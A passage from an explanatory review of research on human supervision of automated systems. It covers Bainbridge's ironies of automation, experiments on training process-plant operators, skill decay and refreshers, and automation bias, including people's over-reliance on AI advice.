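She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor the process for unusual movements. With the leaking vessel, an alarm on the outlet valve's position would have revealed the leak while the level still looked normal. Her paper therefore supports better training, redesign and automatic protection, each under different conditions.

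### Checking decisions and judging results

Bainbridge's argument about speed is separate, and would hold even if skills never faded. When engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person can, using more variables and more exact criteria. A person therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. She added that if a company uses the computer because human judgement isn't good enough, the supervisor has "an impossible task", because they have no sound basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept.

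The first part of this argument is hard to dispute, and training doesn't change it. The second part assumes that judging a result takes the same ability as producing it, which is often false. A controller might adjust the vessel's outlet valve every second, too often for any supervisor to review every adjustment, but anyone with reliable flow readings can work out whether the vessel is filling.

In other cases the assumption is closer to the truth. For example, a program that sets the output of hundreds of generators might keep every power line within its limits now but leave the grid in a state where the loss of one line would overload another. The operator can't see that danger in the present readings and would need a second program to calculate it.

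A bad result may also become visible too late. More than twenty years before Bainbridge, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that human criticism of a fast machine may have no effect until long after it matters. A stop switch doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know they should press it. In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner, who learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier. People can oversee a machine by judging its results only if they can recognise a bad result in time to limit the harm.

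Where people can't intervene in real time, they may still be able to act before or after the event. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish real-time oversight from later review and from limits that people set in advance and can revise. Automatic emergency braking in a car acts too fast for anyone to correct it, but a person may be able to adjust the system's sensitivity or how close an obstacle must be to trigger it. Later review and advance limits affect future decisions but can't correct the one in progress. Speed therefore rules out checking each decision, and sometimes any intervention during the event, but people can still control the rules under which the machine decides.

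Setting a plant's trip limits is a narrower kind of oversight, and often a different person's job. Engineers usually set the limits, and the operator on shift may have no authority to change them. Whoever sets them doesn't need quick reactions, but needs to understand how the process fails and how to interpret records of past events. They also need the knowledge that Bainbridge thought people gain only by using it, so somebody who has never run the process may choose poor limits.

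People may stop requiring real-time approval even where it is still possible. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, predicts that when a system can repair a flaw in seconds, people will treat human approval as a bottleneck and remove it.

### Which kinds of behaviour training should reach

Jens Rasmussen's *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) divided human performance into three kinds. Skill-based behaviour is smooth, practised action that needs no conscious attention, such as easing a valve open. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a rule learned from experience or a written procedure. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so the person has to set a goal, reason from a mental model of the system, and try out plans in their head or on the plant.

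Rasmussen showed how an operator might use one flow meter in all three ways. When holding the flow at its setpoint, the operator responds to the gap between needle and target. If the meter shows some flow when the valve is closed, the operator follows a familiar rule and recalibrates it. If it still shows flow afterwards, the operator has to think about what could cause the reading, and may suspect a leak.

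People find it hard to switch to reasoning, partly because they keep looking for a rule. The operators at Three Mile Island faced a situation for which no procedure had been written. In testimony that Rasmussen quotes, they told Congress that they had been trying to work out which procedure to follow.

For practised faults, training should make the actions automatic and the rules familiar. Symptom-based procedures extend rule-based behaviour to some novel faults, because a crew can respond to a low water level without knowing its cause. For other novel faults, training has to develop knowledge-based behaviour. Rasmussen described this as giving people a "repertoire of possible behaviors for unexpected situations".

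However, Bainbridge observed that people can be impressive problem solvers but are less effective under time pressure. If a fault is new and develops very fast, the operator has no specific rule for it and no time to work one out. Training can then offer at most a general safe response, such as shutting the plant down, which automatic protection can usually do faster.

Heavy drilling may also lead an operator to start an automatic response before noticing that the situation is different. Rasmussen identified this interference from over-learned routines as a problem that would be very difficult to study. It matters for Bainbridge's advice on buying time, because the drills that make operators fast enough for a practised fault could make them worse at handling a novel one that resembles it.

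Better displays can reduce the reasoning a fault requires. Vicente and Rasmussen, in *Ecological Interface Design*, propose that an interface should support all three kinds of behaviour without forcing people into a more demanding one than the task needs. For the vessel, a screen could show the measured level beside the level calculated from the flows. If the sensor stuck, the two values would diverge, and the operator could see the mismatch without working it out.

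### Has experience proved Bainbridge right?

*Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) reassessed Bainbridge's argument by matching her predictions to accidents at sea, in the air and on a pipeline. Barry Strauch, then at the US National Transportation Safety Board, concluded that the problems would persist, because developers can't guarantee a system free of anomalies and the public will therefore insist on human operators. These accidents show that her predictions can come true, but not how often, because the selection leaves out the occasions when an operator took over successfully.

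Overall, airline accidents have become rarer. Strauch notes that two or three major US airline accidents a year were not unusual in 1983, whereas the country's last fatal airline jet accident before he wrote was in 2013. He credits better equipment, procedures, oversight and training together, so it is unclear from the trend how much training contributed. The trend is also consistent with Bainbridge's prediction that people would struggle when they had to take over, because safer equipment can reduce the number of accidents by making those occasions rarer.

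Companies have not always adopted her remedies. The airline in the 2013 accident told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying. Strauch's explanation, which fits Gan and Gan's model, is that training earns no revenue, so companies have little financial reason to provide more than regulators require.

He also blames designers for adding more functions than operators need or can master in the training available. He proposes giving operators only the functions they need in routine and abnormal operation, and adding others only if they demonstrably improve performance. Operators would then have less to learn in training.

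### The case for adaptable operators

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object that engineers tend to treat variation in human performance as a defect and use training and procedures to remove it. Work never goes exactly as its designers imagined, and people keep it going by adjusting what they do. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that attempts to suppress variation remove these adjustments, which every system depends on. Training can make people "shorter", by restricting them to prescribed actions, or "longer", by extending what they can do.

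They give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, which had software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Pilots didn't know the software existed, so they couldn't learn how to deal with it. In hospitals, anaesthetic teams reconfigured a new patient monitor before every operation because its standard display didn't let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure.

These examples show why operators need room to adapt, but adaptation can also hide a problem. Staff at Buncefield kept the depot working by using alarm clocks, which may also have made the faulty gauge seem tolerable. Hollnagel and Dekker accept that variation has to stay within limits, but they don't say how an instructor would recognise those limits during training.

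Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, reach a similar view by considering how many things can go wrong. Checklists pair a condition with a response, but modern aircraft have too many possible states for anyone to list. Twenty components that can each work or fail give more than a million combinations. A good procedure can cover many of these combinations, because many call for the same response, but it can't cover all of them.

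Hancock and colleagues therefore recommend that pilots develop adaptable expertise, meaning the ability to solve unfamiliar problems as well as carry out familiar routines. This is close to Bainbridge's advice to teach general strategies. But Hancock and colleagues also report that resilience is difficult to train and to measure. Without an agreed measure, an airline can't easily tell whether a course has made its pilots more adaptable or has only taught them to handle a few more specific faults. Experiments that give trainees faults they have never met test adaptability more directly.

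### Slowing or narrowing the machine

Designers could limit a machine that people can't keep up with. Bainbridge wrote that if operators must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and work at a rate they can follow, even when that is technically less efficient. *Human-controllable AI* applies this idea to autonomous systems. It suggests that designers may need to reduce the speed or scope of the systems' decisions to match what people can supervise, but acknowledges that this would give up some of the benefit of using AI.

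Designers can slow an automated system down when its decisions can wait. For example, the system could propose rerouting material through a refinery and give a supervisor ten minutes to examine the change. A trip that has to close a valve within two seconds cannot allow that delay, but designers can limit what the system does, for example by letting it close the valve but leaving a person to decide when to restart.

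A slower machine doesn't guarantee better supervision. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. A supervisor who has ten minutes to examine a proposal still needs to understand the process and pay attention. After a hundred sound proposals, the supervisor may approve the next one without reading it.

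## Laboratory experiments on diagnosing faults and forgetting skills

Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for unknown faults, and Rasmussen suspected that over-learned routines could interfere with handling them. Working plants are poor places to test either idea, so psychologists have used simulated plants that students can learn to operate in a few hours and into which researchers can introduce faults.

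### A spacecraft cabin as a test plant

One of these tasks, the Cabin Air Management System (CAMS), models the life-support equipment of a spacecraft. Automatic controllers keep oxygen, carbon dioxide, cabin pressure, temperature and humidity within set ranges. When a component fails, the operator has to hold the drifting variable in range, by hand if necessary, while finding the cause and ordering the right repair. The operator also has two minor chores, reacting to a signal and remembering to do something later, which divide attention as routine work would in a control room. Later versions add an automated diagnostic aid, which researchers can also set to fail.

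The software records every action, and the researchers know exactly which faults each participant has met, so they can separate practised from novel faults far more cleanly than a company could with its own staff. CAMS is also new to almost everyone who takes part. Nobody can buy it, and it follows its own rules rather than real physics, so a student who knows about spaceflight has little advantage. But this also means participants can't use much of what they already know. An operator at the vessel with the stuck sensor could reason from the balance of flows, while a CAMS participant has little to reason from beyond what the researchers taught a few hours earlier.

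### Drill and attention training compared

In *Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance* (2010), Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues tested three ways of teaching CAMS. They randomly assigned 48 engineering and aeronautics students near Zurich to three groups, and 40 finished. Every group spent about three and a quarter hours on the same five faults, including a leaking oxygen valve and a blocked mixer valve.

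The drill group (13 students) memorised the steps for each fault and then worked through them five times. The attention group (also 13) practised each fault three times, and in each exercise did only one of the two main jobs, controlling the cabin or finding the fault. Psychologists call this emphasis shift training, which aims to teach people to divide their attention deliberately. The combined group (14) did the same exercises and also trained in situation awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing and is about to do. From the third fault onwards, the instructor froze the simulation once in each exercise, asked about the state of a variable and what it meant, and discussed the answers. To match the time this took, the attention group heard a talk about recruiting astronauts and watched part of a documentary.

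Everyone took a 45-minute test immediately, two weeks and six weeks after training. Each test included both practised and novel faults. The researchers measured control by the percentage of time that variables spent outside their ranges, and diagnosis by the percentage of wrong answers.

| Fault type and training | Out of range: at once | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | Wrong diagnoses: at once | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
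|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised, drill | 11.6 | 3.5 | 8.6 | 21.5 | 51.3 | 33.3 |
| Practised, attention | 9.5 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 40.0 | 59.0 | 41.0 |
| Practised, combined | 17.6 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 50.0 | 57.1 | 52.4 |
| Novel, drill | 8.8 | 7.4 | 17.5 | 46.2 | 51.3 | 46.2 |
| Novel, attention | 6.6 | 4.3 | 15.5 | 38.5 | 51.3 | 38.5 |
| Novel, combined | 8.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 35.7 |

No training method was better overall at either task. Differences appeared only when the researchers separated practised faults from novel ones. Drill helped most with diagnosing practised faults. Straight after training, the drilled students got 14 of 65 of these diagnoses wrong, compared with 35 of 70 in the combined group. Burkolter and colleagues also concluded that the combined training helped with novel faults.

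The evidence for the combined training is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Averaged over the three tests, the combined group misdiagnosed about 47 per cent of novel faults, the drill group about 48 per cent, and the group with attention training alone about 43 per cent. The statistical result compares each group's performance on novel and practised faults. The combined group did better on novel faults and the drill group did better on practised ones, but much of that contrast comes from the combined group's poor results on practised faults. On novel faults, the combined group was noticeably ahead of the drill group only at six weeks, when it got 15 of 42 wrong against 18 of 39, a gap of about four diagnoses in 40. It also scored no higher on a test of situation awareness, although every group scored so low that the test may have been too hard to show differences between them.

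Because the groups were so small, the researchers worried about missing real effects, so they accepted results that chance alone would produce up to one time in ten, instead of the usual one in twenty. The link between type of training and accuracy on each kind of fault met only this looser standard, while the corresponding results for speed of diagnosis and for control met the usual one.

The students had never practised the "novel" faults, but during the tests they could consult a manual that described 16 faults, with their symptoms and repairs. Only 13 different faults appeared in the whole experiment, so the manual very probably covered the novel ones. Bainbridge was worried about faults that are novel in a stronger sense, because nobody has anticipated them or written down what to do.

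The experiment also cannot show how fast the skills faded. Control was best after two weeks and worse after six, whereas diagnosis was worst after two weeks and then improved, although nobody had practised between tests. Each test used different novel faults, and only one of the five practised faults appeared in all three tests, so lower scores could reflect harder faults rather than forgetting. Burkolter and colleagues suggest that students who felt rusty may have concentrated on diagnosis because they could look up the symptoms in the manual.

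There is stronger evidence that drill helps trainees with the faults they have practised. In an earlier CAMS experiment that Burkolter and colleagues describe, trainees who had drilled diagnosed familiar faults better than those who had learned from their errors or been taught rules of thumb alongside written procedures, even 9 and 13 weeks after training. Another possible remedy for drill's narrowness is to vary the practised failures, which researchers have tried with airline pilots.

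The diagnosis times are also relevant to whether training can prepare people for fast systems. Six weeks after training, drilled students took an average of 274 seconds to identify a practised fault, and students with the combined training took 327. For novel faults, the group averages ranged from 320 to 358 seconds. The training method therefore changed the average time by about a minute at most, in a task that took around five minutes. Experienced operators might well be faster on their own plant. But if a process leaves them only ten seconds, taking a minute off a five-minute diagnosis would not be enough.

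### Theory, rules or procedures

Earlier experimenters had focused on what to tell trainees rather than how to organise their practice. In *A Simulator and Training Technique for Diagnosing Plant Failures from Control Panels* (1975), Duncan and Shepherd described a simulator for teaching people to identify a failure from panel readings. They found it harder to reproduce what operators see than what operators do.

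They also pointed out that it is hard to discover which readings a good diagnostician uses. A researcher can cover the instruments and reveal each one on request, or ask the operator to think aloud. Both methods make people take in or report information one item at a time, so an expert who recognises a pattern across the whole panel would seem to follow a sequence. An instructor who taught that sequence might be teaching something the expert doesn't do.

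In 1977, Shepherd, Marshall, Turner and Duncan compared three ways of preparing people for this sort of task. One group learned nothing about how the plant worked, another learned some simple theory, and a third learned rules for diagnosing failures. The groups did about equally well on failures they had practised, but the group with the rules did best on new ones. Theory alone gave no clear advantage. For the vessel with the stuck sensor, a useful rule might be to suspect any reading that stays flat while the flows around it change. An operator can apply that rule to temperature and pressure readings as well as levels, even on an unfamiliar vessel.

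Morris and Rouse (1985), in *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving*, compared teaching principles with teaching procedures, using a simulation called PLANT. Fluid flows through tanks joined by valves, and the operator tries to maximise production while components fail. One group received minimal instructions. The other three also received operating procedures, the principles of how the variables affect one another, or both. A written test showed that the groups had learned different things, but the type of instruction made no difference to how much they produced or how well they diagnosed unfamiliar failures. The groups with procedures kept the plant steadier, while teaching the principles had no apparent effect on performance.

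Hockey, Sauer and Wastell, in *Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control*, returned to the comparison using CAMS. They trained two groups for six hours, emphasizing how the system works for one and procedures for the other. Participants then ran the system for three hours, with familiar and unfamiliar faults, and noise during the middle hour. Burkolter and colleagues cite this experiment to support the view that people trained in procedures can apply their learning to a narrower range of situations than people trained in how the system works.

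"Theory" probably means different things in these experiments, so their results may not conflict. Someone can pass a written test on how pressure affects flow without knowing which gauge to look at next. The 1977 experiment gave trainees diagnostic rules for where to look, which are closer to what Bainbridge meant by a general strategy. A classroom course on the plant therefore needs exercises in which trainees use what they have learned to find a fault. Shepherd (1992) listed four common types of training in the process industries: teaching basic plant knowledge, instruction on the job, simulators and experience. He argued that companies would train people better if they designed these methods around principles of learning.

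### How quickly skills fade

Reviews of skill decay combine experiments on many tasks, most of which have little to do with industrial plants. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) collected 178 independent results involving 8,719 people. Between the end of training and a test after a period without practice, performance fell by an average of about 0.95 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a typical trainee tested after the break would score below about five in six trainees tested at the end of training.

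The losses did not grow steadily with time. They averaged about 1.0 after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months and 1.4 after three to six months. People do not regain skill just by waiting longer, so the differences must come partly from the tasks and people in each set of studies. Only three results covered gaps of more than a year, and 88 per cent of the data came from laboratories.

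Arthur and colleagues estimated the loss after more than a year at 1.4 standard deviations in their summary and about 1.3 in their detailed results. A fall of 1.4 standard deviations means that the average person drops below about 92 per cent of people who have just finished training. The paper described the average person as performing "at less than 92%" of their earlier level, which makes the loss sound much smaller, at about 8 per cent.

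Performance also fell more on tasks that depended on perception, problem solving and decisions (about 1.15 standard deviations) than on physical tasks (about 0.75). Accuracy fell by about 1.0 standard deviation and speed by about 0.3, so a supervisor who is out of practice may still act quickly but choose the wrong valve.

A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combined 1,344 results from 457 reports and treated time as a continuous variable. People who did not use a skill lost half their gain in accuracy after about six and a half months and half their gain in speed after about 13. The review covers procedures that involve movement, so it applies more directly to following a start-up sequence than to working out why a reading is wrong. The loss of accuracy is still a useful warning for a US chemical plant that gives refresher training only as often as the law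 requires.

Even the size of the loss depends on how researchers measure it. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) concludes that there are still no definitive answers, because many experiments have problems with their design, measurement and analysis. For instance, participants tested after a long gap may relearn the task during the test. Averaging their attempts then hides how badly they did on the first, which is the one that matters when an operator faces an emergency.

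### Which refresher works best

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, counted only that first attempt. They ran three experiments at Ruhr University Bochum, each with 80 engineering students, and analysed the results of 226 students in total. The students learned to start up a simulated plant that separates waste water into purified gas and water. They had to carry out 13 steps in the right order and at the right moments, within three or four minutes, while reporting the level in a tank every 50 seconds.

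The experiments differed in the start-up procedure. In one, the sequence was fixed. In another, the last few steps depended on a temperature. In the remaining one, students had to run a second, shorter sequence at the same time. Training took two hours. A week later, each student had one of three refreshers or none:

- practice, with four start-ups and the manual to hand
- a skill test, with a single start-up, no manual and a story about a town whose water supply depended on it
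- written rehearsal, which included putting the steps in order and finding errors in a sequence, without operating the plant

In the third week, everyone started the plant again without help. The table gives the average number of mistakes as a percentage of the possible mistakes.

| Refresher | Fixed sequence | Sequence with a choice | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26 | 35 | 35 |
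| Skill test | 39 | 60 | 48 |
| Written rehearsal | 42 | 60 | 43 |
| None | 53 | 67 | 64 |

Across the three experiments, students who had a refresher made fewer mistakes than those who had none, and practice worked better than the skill test. The type of refresher accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in mistakes left after allowing for initial performance, which is a large effect by the usual standards of psychology. In the sequence with a choice, however, the three refreshers taken together were not reliably better than no refresher for the start-up itself, and most of the improvement came from practice.

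Among students without a refresher, average production of purified gas in the fixed sequence fell from 337 litres at the end of training to 83 litres two weeks later. In the sequence with a choice, it fell from 396 litres to 19. The drop is somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers compared each student's best of four attempts in training with a single attempt later. But many students clearly could no longer start up the plant.

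Research on schoolwork and word lists suggested that the skill test would be the most effective refresher, since recalling something strengthens memory more than studying it again. Frank and Kluge did not find this effect, but their comparison was uneven because the practice group started the plant four times and the test group only once. They suggest that a skill test might still be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time. That could suit a company with very little simulator time, but the practice group made fewer mistakes. For reactor operators, the result suggests that an annual operating test is not a good substitute for several rehearsals of the same task.

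A refresher in a quiet laboratory might help less in a control room full of anxious managers. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, using the fixed start-up sequence and results from 76 students. Before the final start-up, half the students had to do a mock job interview and count backwards in steps of 17, in front of a camera and two unfriendly people in white coats. The others did a similar exercise without an audience.

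Students without a refresher performed significantly worse than those who had one, whether or not they were under stress. The stress didn't reduce production, but it made students worse at checking the tank level. Stressed operators may therefore complete a familiar procedure while missing signs that something else has gone wrong. In companies' simulator training, an instructor could check whether a crew still notices an unrelated reading while a manager asks when the plant will be back in production.

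### From students to experienced crews

These experiments are better for comparing methods than for predicting how a real crew would perform. Random assignment makes it likely that practice, rather than some difference between the students, reduced the mistakes at start-up. But the error rates come from beginners who had known the plant for a few hours, had no colleagues to correct them, and knew that something would happen within minutes.

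Experience probably slows forgetting, but it may not help with every task. Frank and Kluge note that work experience does not fully prevent skill loss and that time spent on the task itself matters more than years in the job. An operator with 20 years in a refinery may therefore still understand its normal behaviour well but be close to a beginner at a manual start-up done once every five years. The CAMS students also did not use the system between tests, whereas operators see their plant every day, even if they seldom control it by hand.

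The best refresher may also depend on experience. Ruhr University Bochum (2022), summarizing a review by Klostermann and colleagues, reports that less experienced employees benefit more from practical exercises than from purely mental repetition. Frank and Kluge tested only novices, so the advantage they found for practice over written rehearsal may be smaller among experienced workers. The review also found that simple refreshers, such as watching a video, can help people recall a skill. A company could offer these on shift, between simulator sessions.

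Some of this research has moved into industry. In *What should I do now?*, Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) tested short refreshers in the chemical industry. They say the industry has no standard for such training comparable to those in aviation and shipping. In one study, 24 trainee chemical technicians used virtual reality to refresh their emergency skills. They made fewer errors and responded faster. In the other, 45 people took part in three game-like workplace sessions on teamwork skills, and the researchers assessed their awareness and use of those skills before and after. The virtual-reality study is closer to plant work than any experiment with CAMS, but its participants were trainees. Repeating it with qualified operators could show whether people who already know the plant gain as much.

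## Laboratory experiments on over-reliance on automation

In the experiments on drill and refreshers, students found the faults themselves. In many control rooms, software now raises an alarm, suggests a cause and recommends a repair, and the operator has to notice when the software is wrong. Researchers have tried to teach this skill by making the software fail during training.

### Silent alarms and wrong advice

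An omission error is missing a problem because the automation gave no warning. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation from the automation. At the vessel with the stuck level sensor, an operator who waits for an alarm that uses the same sensor makes an omission error. A more elaborate aid might detect that the inflow has risen while the level has not, but wrongly diagnose a faulty inflow meter. An operator who accepts that diagnosis and leaves the outlet valve alone makes a commission error.

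Psychologists group both errors under automation bias, the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of searching for information oneself. They call too little checking "complacency", which sounds like a fault of character, but a busy operator has good reason to attend to something else when an aid has been right for months, and on most days nothing goes wrong as a result.

### A warning compared with experience

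Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether people check an aid better after seeing it fail than after only being told that it can. They recruited 24 engineering students in Berlin and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. The students ran a version of CAMS, the simulated spacecraft cabin, with an aid that reported each fault, named its cause and listed the steps for dealing with it. Each reading appeared for ten seconds when a student clicked on it and was otherwise hidden, so the log showed which readings each student had looked at.

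On the first day, the students learned to find and manage faults by hand. On the second day, the researchers introduced the aid, told everyone that it could fail and warned them to cross-check. For one group, the aid then handled all ten training faults correctly. For the other, it gave no alert for two of them. Students in this second group had to write down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had done.

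The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid dealt correctly with the first nine, missed the tenth, handled the next two, missed the thirteenth and gave a false diagnosis for the last.

| | Warned only | Saw failures in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

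The warning alone had little effect. Four in five students who had received only a warning let the first missed fault continue until a cabin reading passed its outer limit, although they had heard that same day that this could happen.

These percentages come from very few people. In the group that had seen failures, 18 per cent is two students out of eleven. The warned group had twelve students, but its percentages fit eight out of ten and two out of nine rather than any count out of twelve, so the counts seem to leave out two or three students. Even if the two missing from the first count had noticed the fault, two thirds of the warned group would have missed it.

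By the second fault that the automation missed, the groups hardly differed, probably because the warned students had now experienced a miss themselves. They had learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had from two in training. In a real plant, however, the first failure could cause an accident, while in training operators can rely too much on the automation without causing harm.

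### Why the benefit did not spread

During the first nine faults, both groups opened only about 60 per cent of the readings relevant to checking a diagnosis. For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but named the wrong cause, and 17 of the 23 students (about 74 per cent) ordered the wrong repair. The proportion was similar in the two groups. Students had learned from the misses in training to doubt the alarm but not the diagnosis.

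The equal error rates on the last fault are weaker evidence than they seem, because by then the warned students had also experienced two misses. Their checking during the first nine faults is a better comparison, although an experiment with 23 people could easily fail to detect a modest difference.

Companion experiments in the same laboratory used the opposite training, in which the aid raised every alarm but sometimes gave a false diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues report that students who had met false diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly than students who had only been warned. But they opened no more readings than the warned students while the aid reported no fault, so they were no better at watching for a missed alarm. The researchers noticed this in an exploratory analysis, then designed the experiment with missed faults to test it.

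A later experiment with 45 people tested whether the pattern lasts longer than a day. Participants trained for three and a half hours on a simulated plant with automation that either was fully reliable, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. A week later, all of them worked for three hours with automation that failed in both ways. Those who had trained with automation that missed faults were very prone to accept a false diagnosis. False diagnoses also caused many more errors than missed faults, so they are probably the better choice for an instructor with time to rehearse only one kind of failure.

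Bahner and colleagues regard this selective distrust as desirable, because people should trust each function as much as it deserves. An earlier study had found that distrust of one function spread to others, so people may not always be so selective. Selective distrust makes sense if the alarm and the diagnosis use separate instruments, because a failure of one is then little evidence against the other. But if both rely on the same level sensor, an operator who has seen the alarm fail should doubt the diagnosis too, and needs to know how the aid works to realise this.

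### First and second failures

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) used more participants in *Misuse of automation* to examine how people respond when an aid gives a second false diagnosis. They trained 88 engineering students to handle cabin faults by hand, tested them, and warned them to cross-check the aid. Half then received a false diagnosis at the start of the session. Everyone received one at the end, after five or 20 correct diagnoses.

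Nine of the 44 students encountering their first failure followed the wrong advice, compared with 2 of the 44 who had already encountered one. The earlier failure was of the same kind and occurred in the same session, at most a couple of hours before. The result is therefore good evidence that encountering one false diagnosis makes people better at catching another soon afterwards, but it doesn't show how long the improvement lasts.

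Students' trust in the aid fell sharply after an early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to its starting level. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. They opened 97.4 per cent of the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis, compared with 92.0 per cent for students who had not experienced a failure. A company that wants to know whether its operators still check an aid should look at what they check, since their stated trust could be misleading.

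The habit of gathering evidence before deciding may last less well in some tasks than in others. In an experiment on tracking ships with a machine-learning aid, participants first had to gather a lot of evidence before deciding. When they could later choose how much to gather, they gathered less, although they still did better than without the aid.

A longer run of correct advice did not make errors more likely. Among students who had experienced no earlier failure, 6 of 22 followed the false diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after 20. This seems to contradict the idea that reliable automation gradually makes people careless, but two hours is a short time. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), which reports this experiment and an earlier one, acknowledges that such effects develop over months and years in real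 workplaces.

### Looking without seeing

People can make commission errors even after checking the relevant readings, so telling them to check more, as instructors usually do, may not prevent these errors. In the experiment with 88 students, 11 followed the false diagnosis, and five of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The researchers stopped the simulation immediately and asked what the readings had been. Three of the five said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. One could not recall how two readings compared. The fifth knew that the evidence contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain why he had followed it.

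The earlier experiment in Manzey and colleagues' paper had already suggested this problem. Of 42 students using an aid, 18 followed its first false diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened all the necessary readings. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. Students who caught the aid's error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no longer than when the aid had been right.

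Bainbridge similarly observed that operators may copy numbers into a log without taking them in. Requiring operators to open four readings before accepting a diagnosis could have the same result. Before trainees look at the readings, an instructor might instead ask them what each one should be if the aid is right. The instructor could also freeze the simulator just after a trainee accepts a diagnosis and ask what the readings showed, which would reveal inattentive checks that a log records as complete.

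An instructor could use logs to identify some of the people at risk of over-relying on automation before anything goes wrong, and give them more practice. In the 2008 experiment, students who later caught the false diagnosis had opened 89 per cent of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, while those who followed it had opened 49 per cent.

The earlier experiment also tested whether dividing the work differently would help. One aid only diagnosed faults, another also recommended the steps to take, and a third carried out the steps once the student agreed. The false diagnosis was followed by six of 14 students with the first aid, seven of 14 with the second and five of 14 with the third, so leaving students more to do did not reliably protect them, though it did help preserve their manual skill. When the aids were switched off, students who had carried out the steps themselves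 controlled the cabin better than they had at the start, while those with the most automated aid did slightly worse.

Students working alone diagnosed about 91 per cent of faults correctly, while students with a correctly working aid diagnosed nearly all of them. On these figures, an aid that is right more than about four times in five would still produce more correct diagnoses than no aid. That calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but in a plant some are worse than others, because one wrong repair could empty a vessel.

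### Does this mean training can't prevent automation bias?

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that it affects experts and teams as well as novices. They also report that simple practice does not overcome complacency. They argue that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and that automation bias depends on similar processes.

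The experiments support the review's conclusion about instructions. The researchers warned every student who used an aid, and many still made errors. Some students looked at contradictory readings without taking them in, which also fits the idea that attention is central.

The review's conclusion about training holds if "prevented" means "eliminated", since some people still erred after meeting the same kind of failure, but it is too strong if "prevented" means "reduced". When training included faults that the automation missed, omission errors at the first miss fell from 80 to 18 per cent. Meeting one false diagnosis cut commission errors at the next from about 20 to 5 per cent. Manzey took part in all three Berlin studies, and his 2012 paper, which cites the review, suggests that training should include practical experience of automation failures. The review's conclusion is therefore a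 good reason for a company not to rely on training alone, but it hardly justifies dropping such training.

Long experience of a task only partly protects people from over-relying on automation. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced.

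### Learning to supervise AI advice

Most recent experiments on AI advice measure over-reliance without training people to avoid it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw an AI model's two leading answers adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when the model was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. Participants who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers did not show the same pattern. In a control room, the operator could similarly judge whether the inflow and outflow balance before the screen shows the aid's diagnosis.

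*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on judgements about teaching. When the AI supplied a wrong label without explanation, the tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the public about 76 per cent. Familiarity with AI may also help. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), wrong advice misled people in 32.3 per cent of cases if they had used AI before and 40.2 per cent if they had not. But the experienced users were also slightly less willing to accept correct advice when their own answer was wrong. The study did not assign people to gain experience with AI, so other differences between the two groups could explain the result.

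A course that merely makes people suspicious of an aid can look successful if the test contains only wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why a test needs both correct and wrong advice. With one interface, participants followed 67.8 per cent of correct advice and overrode 43.8 per cent of wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4 per cent and overrode 35.4 per cent. The interface changed how often people agreed with the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad. Trials of training should also report both how often people follow correct advice and how often they override wrong advice.

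There is still little direct evidence on preparing people to use AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings reduced the influence of AI errors on people's decisions. In one experiment, the warning gave the percentage of recommendations that were wrong, which is more specific than the general warning the Berlin students received.

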